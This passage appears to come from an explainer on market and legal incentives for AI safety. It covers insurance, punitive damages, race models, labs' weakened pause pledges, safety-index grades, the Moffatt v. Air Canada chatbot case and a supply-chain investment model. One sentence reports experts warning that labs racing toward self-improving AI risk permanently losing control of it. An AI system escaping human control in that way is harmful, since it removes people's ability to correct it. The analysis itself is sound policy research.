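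Developers could make more money available for such losses by selling part of the risk to investors through a catastrophe bond. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how this could work for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a regular return. If a disaster meets conditions specified in advance, the entity uses the money for compensation and the investors lose some or all of it. Because the money is set aside from the start, the payer can't go bankrupt before compensation is due. But the bond will encourage care only if safer developers get better terms, and for that investors would need to know which developers are safer.

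### Could insurers police the laboratories?

Trout proposes an insurance mandate that would apply only to a few major developers and only to catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. The mandate would encourage a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. It would also bar developers from relying on a "pure captive", an insurer that covers only the company that owns it.

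Trout admires markets but favors a single insurer. Competing insurers can win business by charging too little or asking too few questions, and they have little reason to pay for safety research that rivals' customers could use. One insurer covering every frontier laboratory would keep most of the benefit of that research and would see problems across the industry. Trout also thinks the plan would work best if developers were liable regardless of fault, which would leave lawyers less to argue about.

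Trout's employer insures AI but did not fund the research, which the Centre for the Governance of AI supported. A mutual owned by the laboratories would not obviously help a young insurer looking for customers, though a mandate would draw attention to the whole field.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's 2025 paper *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* argues the sceptical side, using lessons from cybersecurity. Trout concedes to the sceptics that insurers have underpriced risks to gain market share and failed to coordinate with each other, and that some have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information instead of becoming safer. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff argued that legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, undermines cybersecurity. If lawyers run the inquiry after a breach, the company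 may keep the findings private, and insurers learn less about how to prevent the next one.

Cyber insurance is probably a better guide to AI than Texas oil wells. An insurer can count a driller's wells and look up its violations, whereas cyberattacks change constantly and can hit many customers through the same software. Trout's design answers some of the criticism, because a single insurer has no competitors to undercut and can collect information from every laboratory. But that insurer would still have to judge systems that the laboratories don't fully understand.

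Another difficulty is that the policy would have to be very large. If a laboratory worth $800 billion had to buy $200 billion of accurately priced cover on top of its own assets, it would behave as though it had $1 trillion to lose. In Ball's example, it would then leave 5 times too much risk instead of 6.25 times. That is a modest improvement for a policy 4,000 times the size of Munich Re's limit. Inspections might achieve more than the premium if the insurer could refuse to cover a dangerous project and the law banned projects without cover.

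A Lawfare contributor suggests making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company can't pay for. If five companies were each worth $800 billion, up to $4 trillion would be available for victims. The careless company would still lose only its own $800 billion, but the other four would have a strong reason to watch it. They would need access to its work to do this well. A careful company might also reasonably object to paying for a reckless rival.

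Firms buy liability insurance mainly because courts can make them pay damages, though investors may also ask for it. Texas drillers posted bonds because the state required them to. Insurance can be called a market solution because private companies set the prices and carry out the inspections. But if an insurance mandate makes a laboratory safer, that does not show that market incentives alone, in the strict sense, would have been enough. A mandate written for AI developers would not count as market incentives alone even in the broad sense.

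### Damages for near misses

Courts normally award compensatory damages, which aim to put victims back where they would have been without the injury. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that these damages can't deter a disaster that kills a million people, because the company would go bankrupt and most victims would get nothing. An essay in the magazine Noema, *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, adds that nobody could sue after human extinction. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe, Weil would have courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, so that the developer pays extra for the larger risk it took. His proposal would not need a new insurance scheme.

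Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $5 trillion attack, and that the developer could pay $800 billion of the damage. The unpaid $4.2 trillion has an expected value of $420 million. Suppose also that the same weakness has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss that does $10 million of damage. After a near miss, a court could add $4.2 billion in punitive damages, a huge award but one the developer can pay. The developer would then expect to pay $420 million in punitive damages, the same amount it could otherwise ignore.

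This depends on near misses being fairly common. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 1,000, the award would have to be $420 billion, which might bankrupt the developer. If a catastrophe happened without a smaller incident first, the court would have nothing to punish beforehand.

Judges would also struggle to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, using evidence from experts who disagree. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the punitive award in the example is 420 times the compensation. Courts could begin to apply Weil's idea through ordinary injury law, which keeps it within the broad sense of "alone", but awards large enough to close the gap might require a change in constitutional doctrine.

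Punitive damages could also lead developers to train away the near misses without removing the larger danger, as customers' complaints might. Courts could reduce this problem by reserving the largest awards for harms whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely. But they would need to know which failures share a cause, and AI researchers often can't yet tell them.

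## Find out whether rivals reward or punish care

A firm that would gain from care if it had the market to itself may still skimp when a rival is close behind. Suppose two firms are developing similar software, and each can be careful, which takes longer, or go fast. The table gives each firm's payoff, with the first firm's first:

| | Second firm is careful | Second firm goes fast |
|---|---|---|
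| First firm is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| First firm goes fast | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each firm does better by going fast, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival is fast. So both go fast and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Economists call this a collective action problem.

Now suppose that buyers can see a fast firm's failures, and that it loses 3 in sales as a result. Against a careful rival, a firm then earns 2 by going fast and still earns 3 by taking care. Against a fast rival, it loses 1 by going fast and still earns 1 by taking care. Care is now the better choice whatever the rival does.

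The expected penalty has to exceed 2 to have this effect, so it matters how often buyers notice. If they notice half the time, the expected penalty is 1.5. Each firm then does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so the likely result is one careful firm and one fast one. If buyers notice one time in ten, both firms go fast again. The table leaves out harm to strangers, so even two "careful" firms may take too little care to protect anyone but their customers.

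This game can arise with narrow software as well as general-purpose software, for example between two start-ups hurrying to sell programs that read X-rays. But the prize for speed is usually smaller for a narrow product, because its maker can win only one market. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for general-purpose models may eventually cover the whole economy, and that the advantages of moving first are high. So a larger penalty is needed to offset the prize for speed in general-purpose models.

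Rivals also make the penalty possible by giving dissatisfied customers somewhere else to go. Vipra and Korinek expect few firms at the frontier, since a model costs a great deal to train and little to run. They think this concentration would weaken market discipline but might also let developers spend more on safety, because they would face less pressure to release quickly.

### A race that only one team can win

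The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), leaves out customers. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

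A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. A high μ means skill matters more than risk-taking.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives

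s = μ/(e·n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. When the result is below 1, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the safety of the winning AI.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
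|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, information makes the race more dangerous because a close race tempts the leader to take risks. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. If the leader were any safer, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. When e is 1, a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts the risk with two fully informed teams from 42 to 23 per cent.

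More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

These percentages come from invented settings and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the smallest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) relaxes both assumptions. In its model, making every team's capability public is often safer when a small lead improves a team's chances only slightly, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The race becomes more dangerous if the losers' systems can do harm too,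 partly because each team then relies on the others to be careful.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

A newer model shows how competition might lead developers to build a system they realise is unsafe, which LeCun argued they would not do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

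They also find a critical market size above which achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there, yet the firms still race. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI.

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a disaster costs each firm 150, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent whoever builds the system. Building it is worth 50 − 75 = −25 to a firm, while letting the rival build it is worth −75. Each firm would get 0 if nobody built it, but no firm can bring that about by itself. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

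In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because a firm that isn't desperate for speed will spend some of the extra on safety. Limiting resources to slow everyone down is therefore not always the remedy. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that, in the model, laboratories also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since common rules would relieve the pressure on each to keep up.

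The result depends on firms expecting a single enormous prize and a disaster that would harm everyone. A company selling fraud detection faces neither. If its product would lose money, it can leave the market, and its competitors' mistakes will mostly hurt their own customers.

### Whether rivals can stop together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but added that an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such a deal is hard to get.

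In one model, two firms improve their technology until each decides to stop for good. The more advanced technology determines the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits, and the risk ends only when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both are known to be rational, neither races forever. Either firm can stop first, knowing that the other will see this and have no reason to continue alone.

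Even then, firms may stop too late, because they consider their own profits and not everyone else's losses. A firm that expects its rival to stand still will keep developing as long as this raises its profits by a larger percentage each year than the annual risk of disaster. If development raises profits by 20 per cent a year, the firm will tolerate an annual risk of almost 20 per cent.

If firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay, each would rather stop second. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops, and disaster is then certain. Distrust can also lead to disaster, and does so in every equilibrium if each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or continue until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.

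This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' result that knowing how capable a rival is can intensify a race, because knowing that the rival has stopped is different information and can end the race.

Askell and colleagues approached the same problem through the kind of game at the start of this section. They identified five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate, which here means keeping up an acceptable level of care:

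- **High trust:** the company is more confident that its rival will be careful.
- **Shared upside:** it expects more when both are careful (the 3 in the first table).
- **Low exposure:** it loses less by being careful alone (a higher number in place of the 1).
- **Low advantage:** it gains less by going fast against a careful rival (a lower number in place of the 5).
- **Shared downside:** it expects less when both go fast (a lower number in place of the 2).

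A company should be careful if care has a higher expected payoff than speed, given the probability p that its rival will be careful. In the original game, the expected payoff is 3p + 1(1 − p) for care and 5p + 2(1 − p) for speed, so speed is better even if the company is certain that its rival will be careful. But if something reduced the 5 to 2.5, care would be the better choice for any company more than two-thirds confident in its rival. Buyers can lower that payoff by paying less for unsafe products, and courts and regulators can lower it too.

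Repeated competition also encourages care. Suppose each firm stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast for ever. A firm that goes fast first gains 2 in that round but loses 1 in every later round, so it is better off staying careful if it values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. Suppliers of ordinary software, who release new versions year after year, are in roughly this position. As Askell and colleagues point out, very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once, with no later rounds in which to retaliate.

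Companies in other dangerous industries have cooperated on safety, though not always successfully. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme in the US chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose sanctions.

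### What the laboratories promised and did

Researchers have begun to check whether developers of general-purpose models keep their many public promises about safety. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

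The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83, and Apple lowest, with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company may guard its weights well but prefer not to describe how, and some of the eleven companies mostly don't develop models. The scores also don't show whether the promise changed what a company did. But a buyer or rival deciding whom to trust has only the public record, and it contains no evidence of about half of what the companies promised.

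In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, twenty companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had still not published a framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve that existed against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

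The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its "existential safety" grades cover plans for keeping control of far more capable AI.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
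| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

The grades are the averaged opinions of seven experts. Two of them, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have long argued that the industry needs outside control, and the institute campaigns on the dangers of AI. A different panel might have given higher grades. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades themselves, since it partly reflects facts such as whether a company has published a framework.

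The Future of Life Institute wants the index to counter competitive pressure by making companies' safety practices comparable, which puts their reputations at stake. Of the eight companies in both editions, one improved and four got worse. By contrast, the makers of face analysis software released better versions within seven months of a critical audit. They had one measurable fault to fix, and fixing it improved the product, whereas a laboratory that wants a better grade may have to delay a release.

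### Promises that depend on rivals

The July index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to being too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

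Some of the new wording refers to competitors directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks dangerous abilities and guards against them. When OpenAI introduced the second version that April, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

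The clause seems to remain in place. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the July index still lists the clause among its weaknesses.

A conditional promise can be sensible. In the repeated game, both firms stay careful because each threatens to go fast if the other does, and a company that can match its rivals has less to fear from being careful first. But the threat only works on rivals that are already careful and would mind losing the arrangement. A laboratory with no framework, such as DeepSeek, could satisfy OpenAI's first requirement with a single release. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous model is available, each of five other laboratories might honestly conclude that its own would add little risk.

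Anthropic's change was more drastic because its promise had been the strictest. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if a model became dangerously capable before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

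Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, collects the reasons Anthropic's staff gave. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure, but his point means that a strict promise can corrupt the tests that are supposed to trigger it.

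The race models partly support Anthropic's first reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger remains if only one firm stops. But Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. Kaplan's remark suggests that Anthropic's pledge had no such effect, perhaps because rivals never expected the company to keep it. A company also has an interest in blaming competitors for a decision that benefits it. Still, the laboratory with the best safety grade in the industry has said that keeping its main promise alone would put it at too great a disadvantage, which is strong evidence that competition at the frontier punishes care.

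The experts who graded the July index sharply criticised the change. One said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommends that the company reverse it. Several of the experts also described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that can improve itself, at the risk of permanently losing control of it.

Criticising a company for such a retreat may lead other companies to conclude that it is safer to promise little. Anthropic was open to the criticism only because it had made a strict promise, and a rival that never promised to pause cannot be criticised for withdrawing that promise.

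Laboratories can also keep a promise on paper but interpret it loosely. Gallagher reports that xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. When critics accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the required safeguards, it called the wording of its own framework ambiguous. No outside body was responsible for settling either dispute before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these frameworks have no standardised external audits, and that most lack the numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

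### Evidence that care can pay

Some safety work also improves the product, although the race models treat safety and speed as alternatives. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers began largely as research into making AI do what its users want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The same technique helped make ChatGPT usable by the general public. A laboratory that skipped this work to save time would have had a worse product to sell.

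Companies evidently believe that a reputation for safety attracts customers. One of the index's reviewers complained of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than the alternatives even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks. The three companies with the best grades are also among the most successful commercially, which a simple race to the bottom would not produce. But their success may explain their grades, since a rich company can more easily pay for a large safety team.

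According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract after refusing a demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Good practice can also spread between rivals. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a framework the following May. Gallagher notes that the leading laboratories' frameworks all have a similar structure, in which reaching a risk threshold triggers particular safeguards. No law required the early frameworks. But the copying has been selective, as Stelling and colleagues' figures show. One laboratory after another has since weakened its pledge to pause, so competitors seem to copy each other's weakened commitments about as readily as their improvements.

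Finally, being first may matter less than the laboratories think. Askell and colleagues cite research on other industries in which late entrants often did better than pioneers. A late entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and it knows more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. Anthropic, for example, released its chatbot Claude months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear market leader in 2023. By early 2026, according to Gallagher, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year.

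If late entry is often profitable, a laboratory would lose much less by taking an extra six months over safety than the first table suggests. The 5 for going fast would be closer to 3, and a modest penalty from buyers would make care worthwhile. This is good reason to doubt that ordinary competition between chatbots must end in a race to the bottom. It is less reassuring about the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because a firm can profit from arriving second only if there is still a market to enter after the first firm arrives.

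## Find out who in the supply chain pays for safety

A company that sells a narrow product often rents the model inside it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that a third of AI uses at the financial firms surveyed came from outside suppliers, up from 17 per cent in 2022. Three companies accounted for 44 per cent of the model suppliers the firms reported.

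*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations in the wider network. Its coverage is most complete around the 36 large model developers where the search started. Some chains have several links, as when ByteDance used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Cen and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations produce a system together.

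Anyone judging such a product therefore has to ask which company gains from making it safer, and whether the same company can do so most cheaply.

### The company that customers can reach

Customers usually complain to the company whose name is on the product. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Another page of the website ruled this out. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

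In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives told people, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. A commentary by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), describes the decision as an incremental development of the law, which had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools.

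Air Canada, a product firm, had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, but the case is not evidence that a model provider avoided liability. The airline told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so it is unclear from the decision whether another company's model was involved. Either way, the airline was the right company to hold responsible, because no outside provider could be expected to know its refund rules.

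The ruling relied on the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, so it supports the claim only in the broad sense of "alone". A year before the ruling, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund, although it said it had offered a $200 coupon.

### Tsoy's model, move by move

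The most detailed analysis of how these incentives work along a supply chain is by Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. The model has one provider of a large language model and several competing product firms, such as travel agencies that use the model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers through lost reputation or penalties. The provider suffers no direct loss. The companies act in this order:

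1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and the quantities on sale determine prices.

Each company anticipates how the others will respond later. When the provider and a firm bargain, they split the gain from making a deal, relative to the firm carrying on without AI. By then the provider has already paid for its safety training, so it cannot threaten to skip the training unless the firm pays for it.

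Accidents become rarer as the amount of safety data grows. Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit sold, including accidents but not the provider's fee, as

c = a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ

Here a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, and b is the accident cost that training can remove. N is the effective amount of safety data behind the product. The firm collects k batches of data and the provider collects n, counted so that n = 1 stands for the model before any extra training. The learning exponent β sets how quickly accidents fall. If β is 1, doubling N halves the removable cost. The transfer exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general safety data are less useful for a particular task than the firm's own. If ρ is 0.5, 400 batches of the provider's data are as useful as 20 of the firm's.

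A firm keeps adding data until one more batch costs as much as it saves. This gives the firm's investment, k*:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The firm's target for N is k_m, and it adds whatever the provider has left undone. λ is what a batch costs the firm, and A is the profit the firm loses for each unit by which its cost c rises:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))·M·q* / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))]

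In this formula, m is the number of firms, M is the number of consumers, and q* is the amount each firm would sell to each consumer if the model were perfectly trained. Substitutability, γ, runs from near 0 for unrelated products to near 1 for almost identical ones. The formulas are approximations that hold when AI changes the firms' costs only modestly, so that no firm can use it to drive out its rivals.

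Suppose β is 1, a batch costs a firm $16,000, and accidents cost it $160 million/N in lost profit. The target is then √(160,000,000/16,000) = 100 batches, which reduces the lost profit to $1.6 million. If the provider has supplied the equivalent of 20 batches, each firm adds 80.

### When competition buys more safety than the industry wants

With five firms, a substitutability of 0.8 and a learning exponent of 1, the firms' target is about 1.9 times the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. In the example, the firms target 100 batches, but 52 would maximise total profit. An agency that reduces its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from the other four. With these settings, those rivals together lose 73 cents for every dollar the agency gains. The agency ignores their loss, so it values a cost reduction 3.7 times as highly as the industry does, and the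 target rises with the square root of that value.

Tsoy also compares the firms' target with the level that maximises "market welfare", the sum of industry profit and consumers' gains from buying the products. The firms' target is 100 batches, about 1.1 times the welfare-maximising level of 92. Competition encourages safety here because safety training lowers a firm's costs, whereas in a race between laboratories such training slows them down.

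The result depends on strong competition. With only two firms, the target is always below the welfare level, however similar their products are. More rivals also leave each firm with less business to protect, so going from five firms to ten in a market of the same size would cut each firm's target by about 22 per cent.

A more serious limit is that market welfare leaves out harm to consumers from accidents. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix, and it can reverse the result. Suppose training could remove all of the harm that the firms don't pay for. Once that harm exceeds about 22 per cent of the removable accident cost that the firms do bear, the five firms invest too little. If the two amounts are equal, their target is 20 per cent below the best level. If the unpaid harm is nine times as large, the target is 63 per cent too low. The same arithmetic applies when the victims are strangers,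 which brings back the earlier question of who is harmed. (Some harm may be impossible to train away. It grows with sales, so making a product safer and cheaper can also increase it.)

### Why the provider holds back

The provider can often improve safety more cheaply than its customers because one round of training benefits them all. Suppose its data cost $1,000 a batch and the transfer exponent is 0.5. Suppose also that firms pay a subscription, and that the provider's bargaining power is 0.5, so it gets half the gain from each deal. The table compares the provider's own choice with what would be best for the six companies together, given the firms' target of 100:

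| | Provider's choice | Coordinated optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's batches | 400 | 1,600 |
| Their worth in a firm's own batches | 20 | 40 |
| Batches added by each firm | 80 | 60 |
| Provider's spending | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Five firms' spending | $6.4 million | $4.8 million |
| Total spending | $6.8 million | $6.4 million |
| Effective safety data per product | 100 | 100 |

Going from 400 batches to 1,600 would cost the provider $1.2 million and save the firms $1.6 million. But the provider could recover only half of that saving, $0.8 million, through higher fees, so it stops at 400 batches, a quarter of the number that would be best for the provider and the firms combined.

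The general formula explains the quarter. While the firms still invest, the provider chooses

n = (m·φ·ρ·λ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

where φ is its bargaining power and λ_p is what a batch costs it. The coordinated optimum is the same expression without φ. The ratio between them is therefore φ^(1/(1−ρ)), which is 0.5² = 1/4.

Charging per use makes the shortfall worse. A higher fee per use raises a firm's costs and causes it to lose sales to rivals, so in the example each extra dollar the provider receives costs the firm about $1.41. As a result, the provider gets a smaller share of the gain and invests about an eighth of the optimal amount.

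The firms would benefit collectively from paying the provider to do more on safety. But each firm bargains separately after training is finished and would like the others to pay. Tsoy identifies this as a collective action problem.

As long as the firms still invest in safety data, the provider's decision to hold back on its own wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because the firms make up the difference. If the provider's data were so cheap that the firms added none of their own, the amount the provider supplied would determine the safety of every product. With the same five firms and subscription terms, the effective safety data would then be about 16 per cent below the level that maximises market welfare.

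Real firms may not be able to make up the difference so reliably. A small company that rents a model over the internet may only be able to write instructions for it and filter its answers, and may not know what the provider left undone. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins et al., 2025) found that explanations can pass imperfectly from one company to the next and cause misunderstandings.

Product firms also have little reason to pay for safeguards against misuse, which mostly protect strangers. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grow. The finding that competition can produce plenty of safety therefore supports the claim about narrow products where their faults hurt the firms that sell them. It does not show that customers' fees would give a provider enough reason to prevent a disaster.

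The main model also has only one provider. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches an argument that adding providers would lower the fees without changing how much anyone invests, as long as switching between providers is costly. If switching were free, competition would eliminate all the providers' profit from serving customers. Tsoy leaves a full treatment of competing providers to later work. Nobody has yet tested any of these theoretical results against what providers and product firms actually spend.

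### Rules for product firms and rules for providers

Tsoy models what would happen if regulators set and perfectly enforced a minimum level of safety. A rule for finished products has no effect if it requires less than the firms already do, as with a minimum of 90 batches in the example. A minimum of 120 makes each firm add 100 batches instead of 80, while the provider still supplies 400. Each firm spends $320,000 more on training and recovers about $267,000 of that through fewer accidents. A much stricter rule could persuade firms not to use the provider's model at all.

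If regulators instead set a minimum of 1,600 batches for the provider, it would do more and the firms correspondingly less. The products would be no safer, but the industry would save $0.4 million. To make the products safer, regulators would have to require more than 10,000 batches, 25 times what the provider would choose. A rule that strict might drive the provider out of the market.

Fines for accidents raise b. With a learning exponent of 1, quadrupling b doubles the firms' target but lowers their profits. Subsidies also increase investment, but somebody has to fund them. While the firms are still investing, subsidizing them makes products safer, whereas subsidizing the provider mainly reduces the waste.

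In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never makes products less safe as long as the companies stay in the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reached a different conclusion in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Their simplest model has one provider and one product firm, which share revenue equal to the product's final safety level. The provider adds safety first, then the product firm does, and each pays the square of what it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 and each company earns 0.1875.

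Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49. The provider can choose to add no safety, knowing that the firm must supply all of it to stay in business. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, the firm's falls to about 0.005, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A minimum just above 0.375 would reduce safety the most, by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where the two companies share the revenue, some weak rule has this effect.

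Rules for both companies can do much better. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. The companies could not rely on an informal agreement, because the firm moves last and would do best by stopping at 0.75 once the provider had reached 0.5, leaving the provider with only 0.125. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

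The two models disagree because their product firms respond differently to the provider. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated firm adds 0.25 regardless of what the provider does, so a provider that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A minimum standard removes that penalty by forcing the firm to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's firms already make up the shortfall to reach their own target, so a weak standard gives the provider no new reason to do less. Tsoy attributes the difference to the other model's simplified costs and its lack of competition between product firms.

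Someone assessing a real product could ask what its maker does when the provider releases a safer model. If the maker cuts back its own safety work, Tsoy's model is probably the better guide. If the maker keeps up its safety work, a weak rule aimed only at product firms is more likely to backfire.

### Making the provider liable

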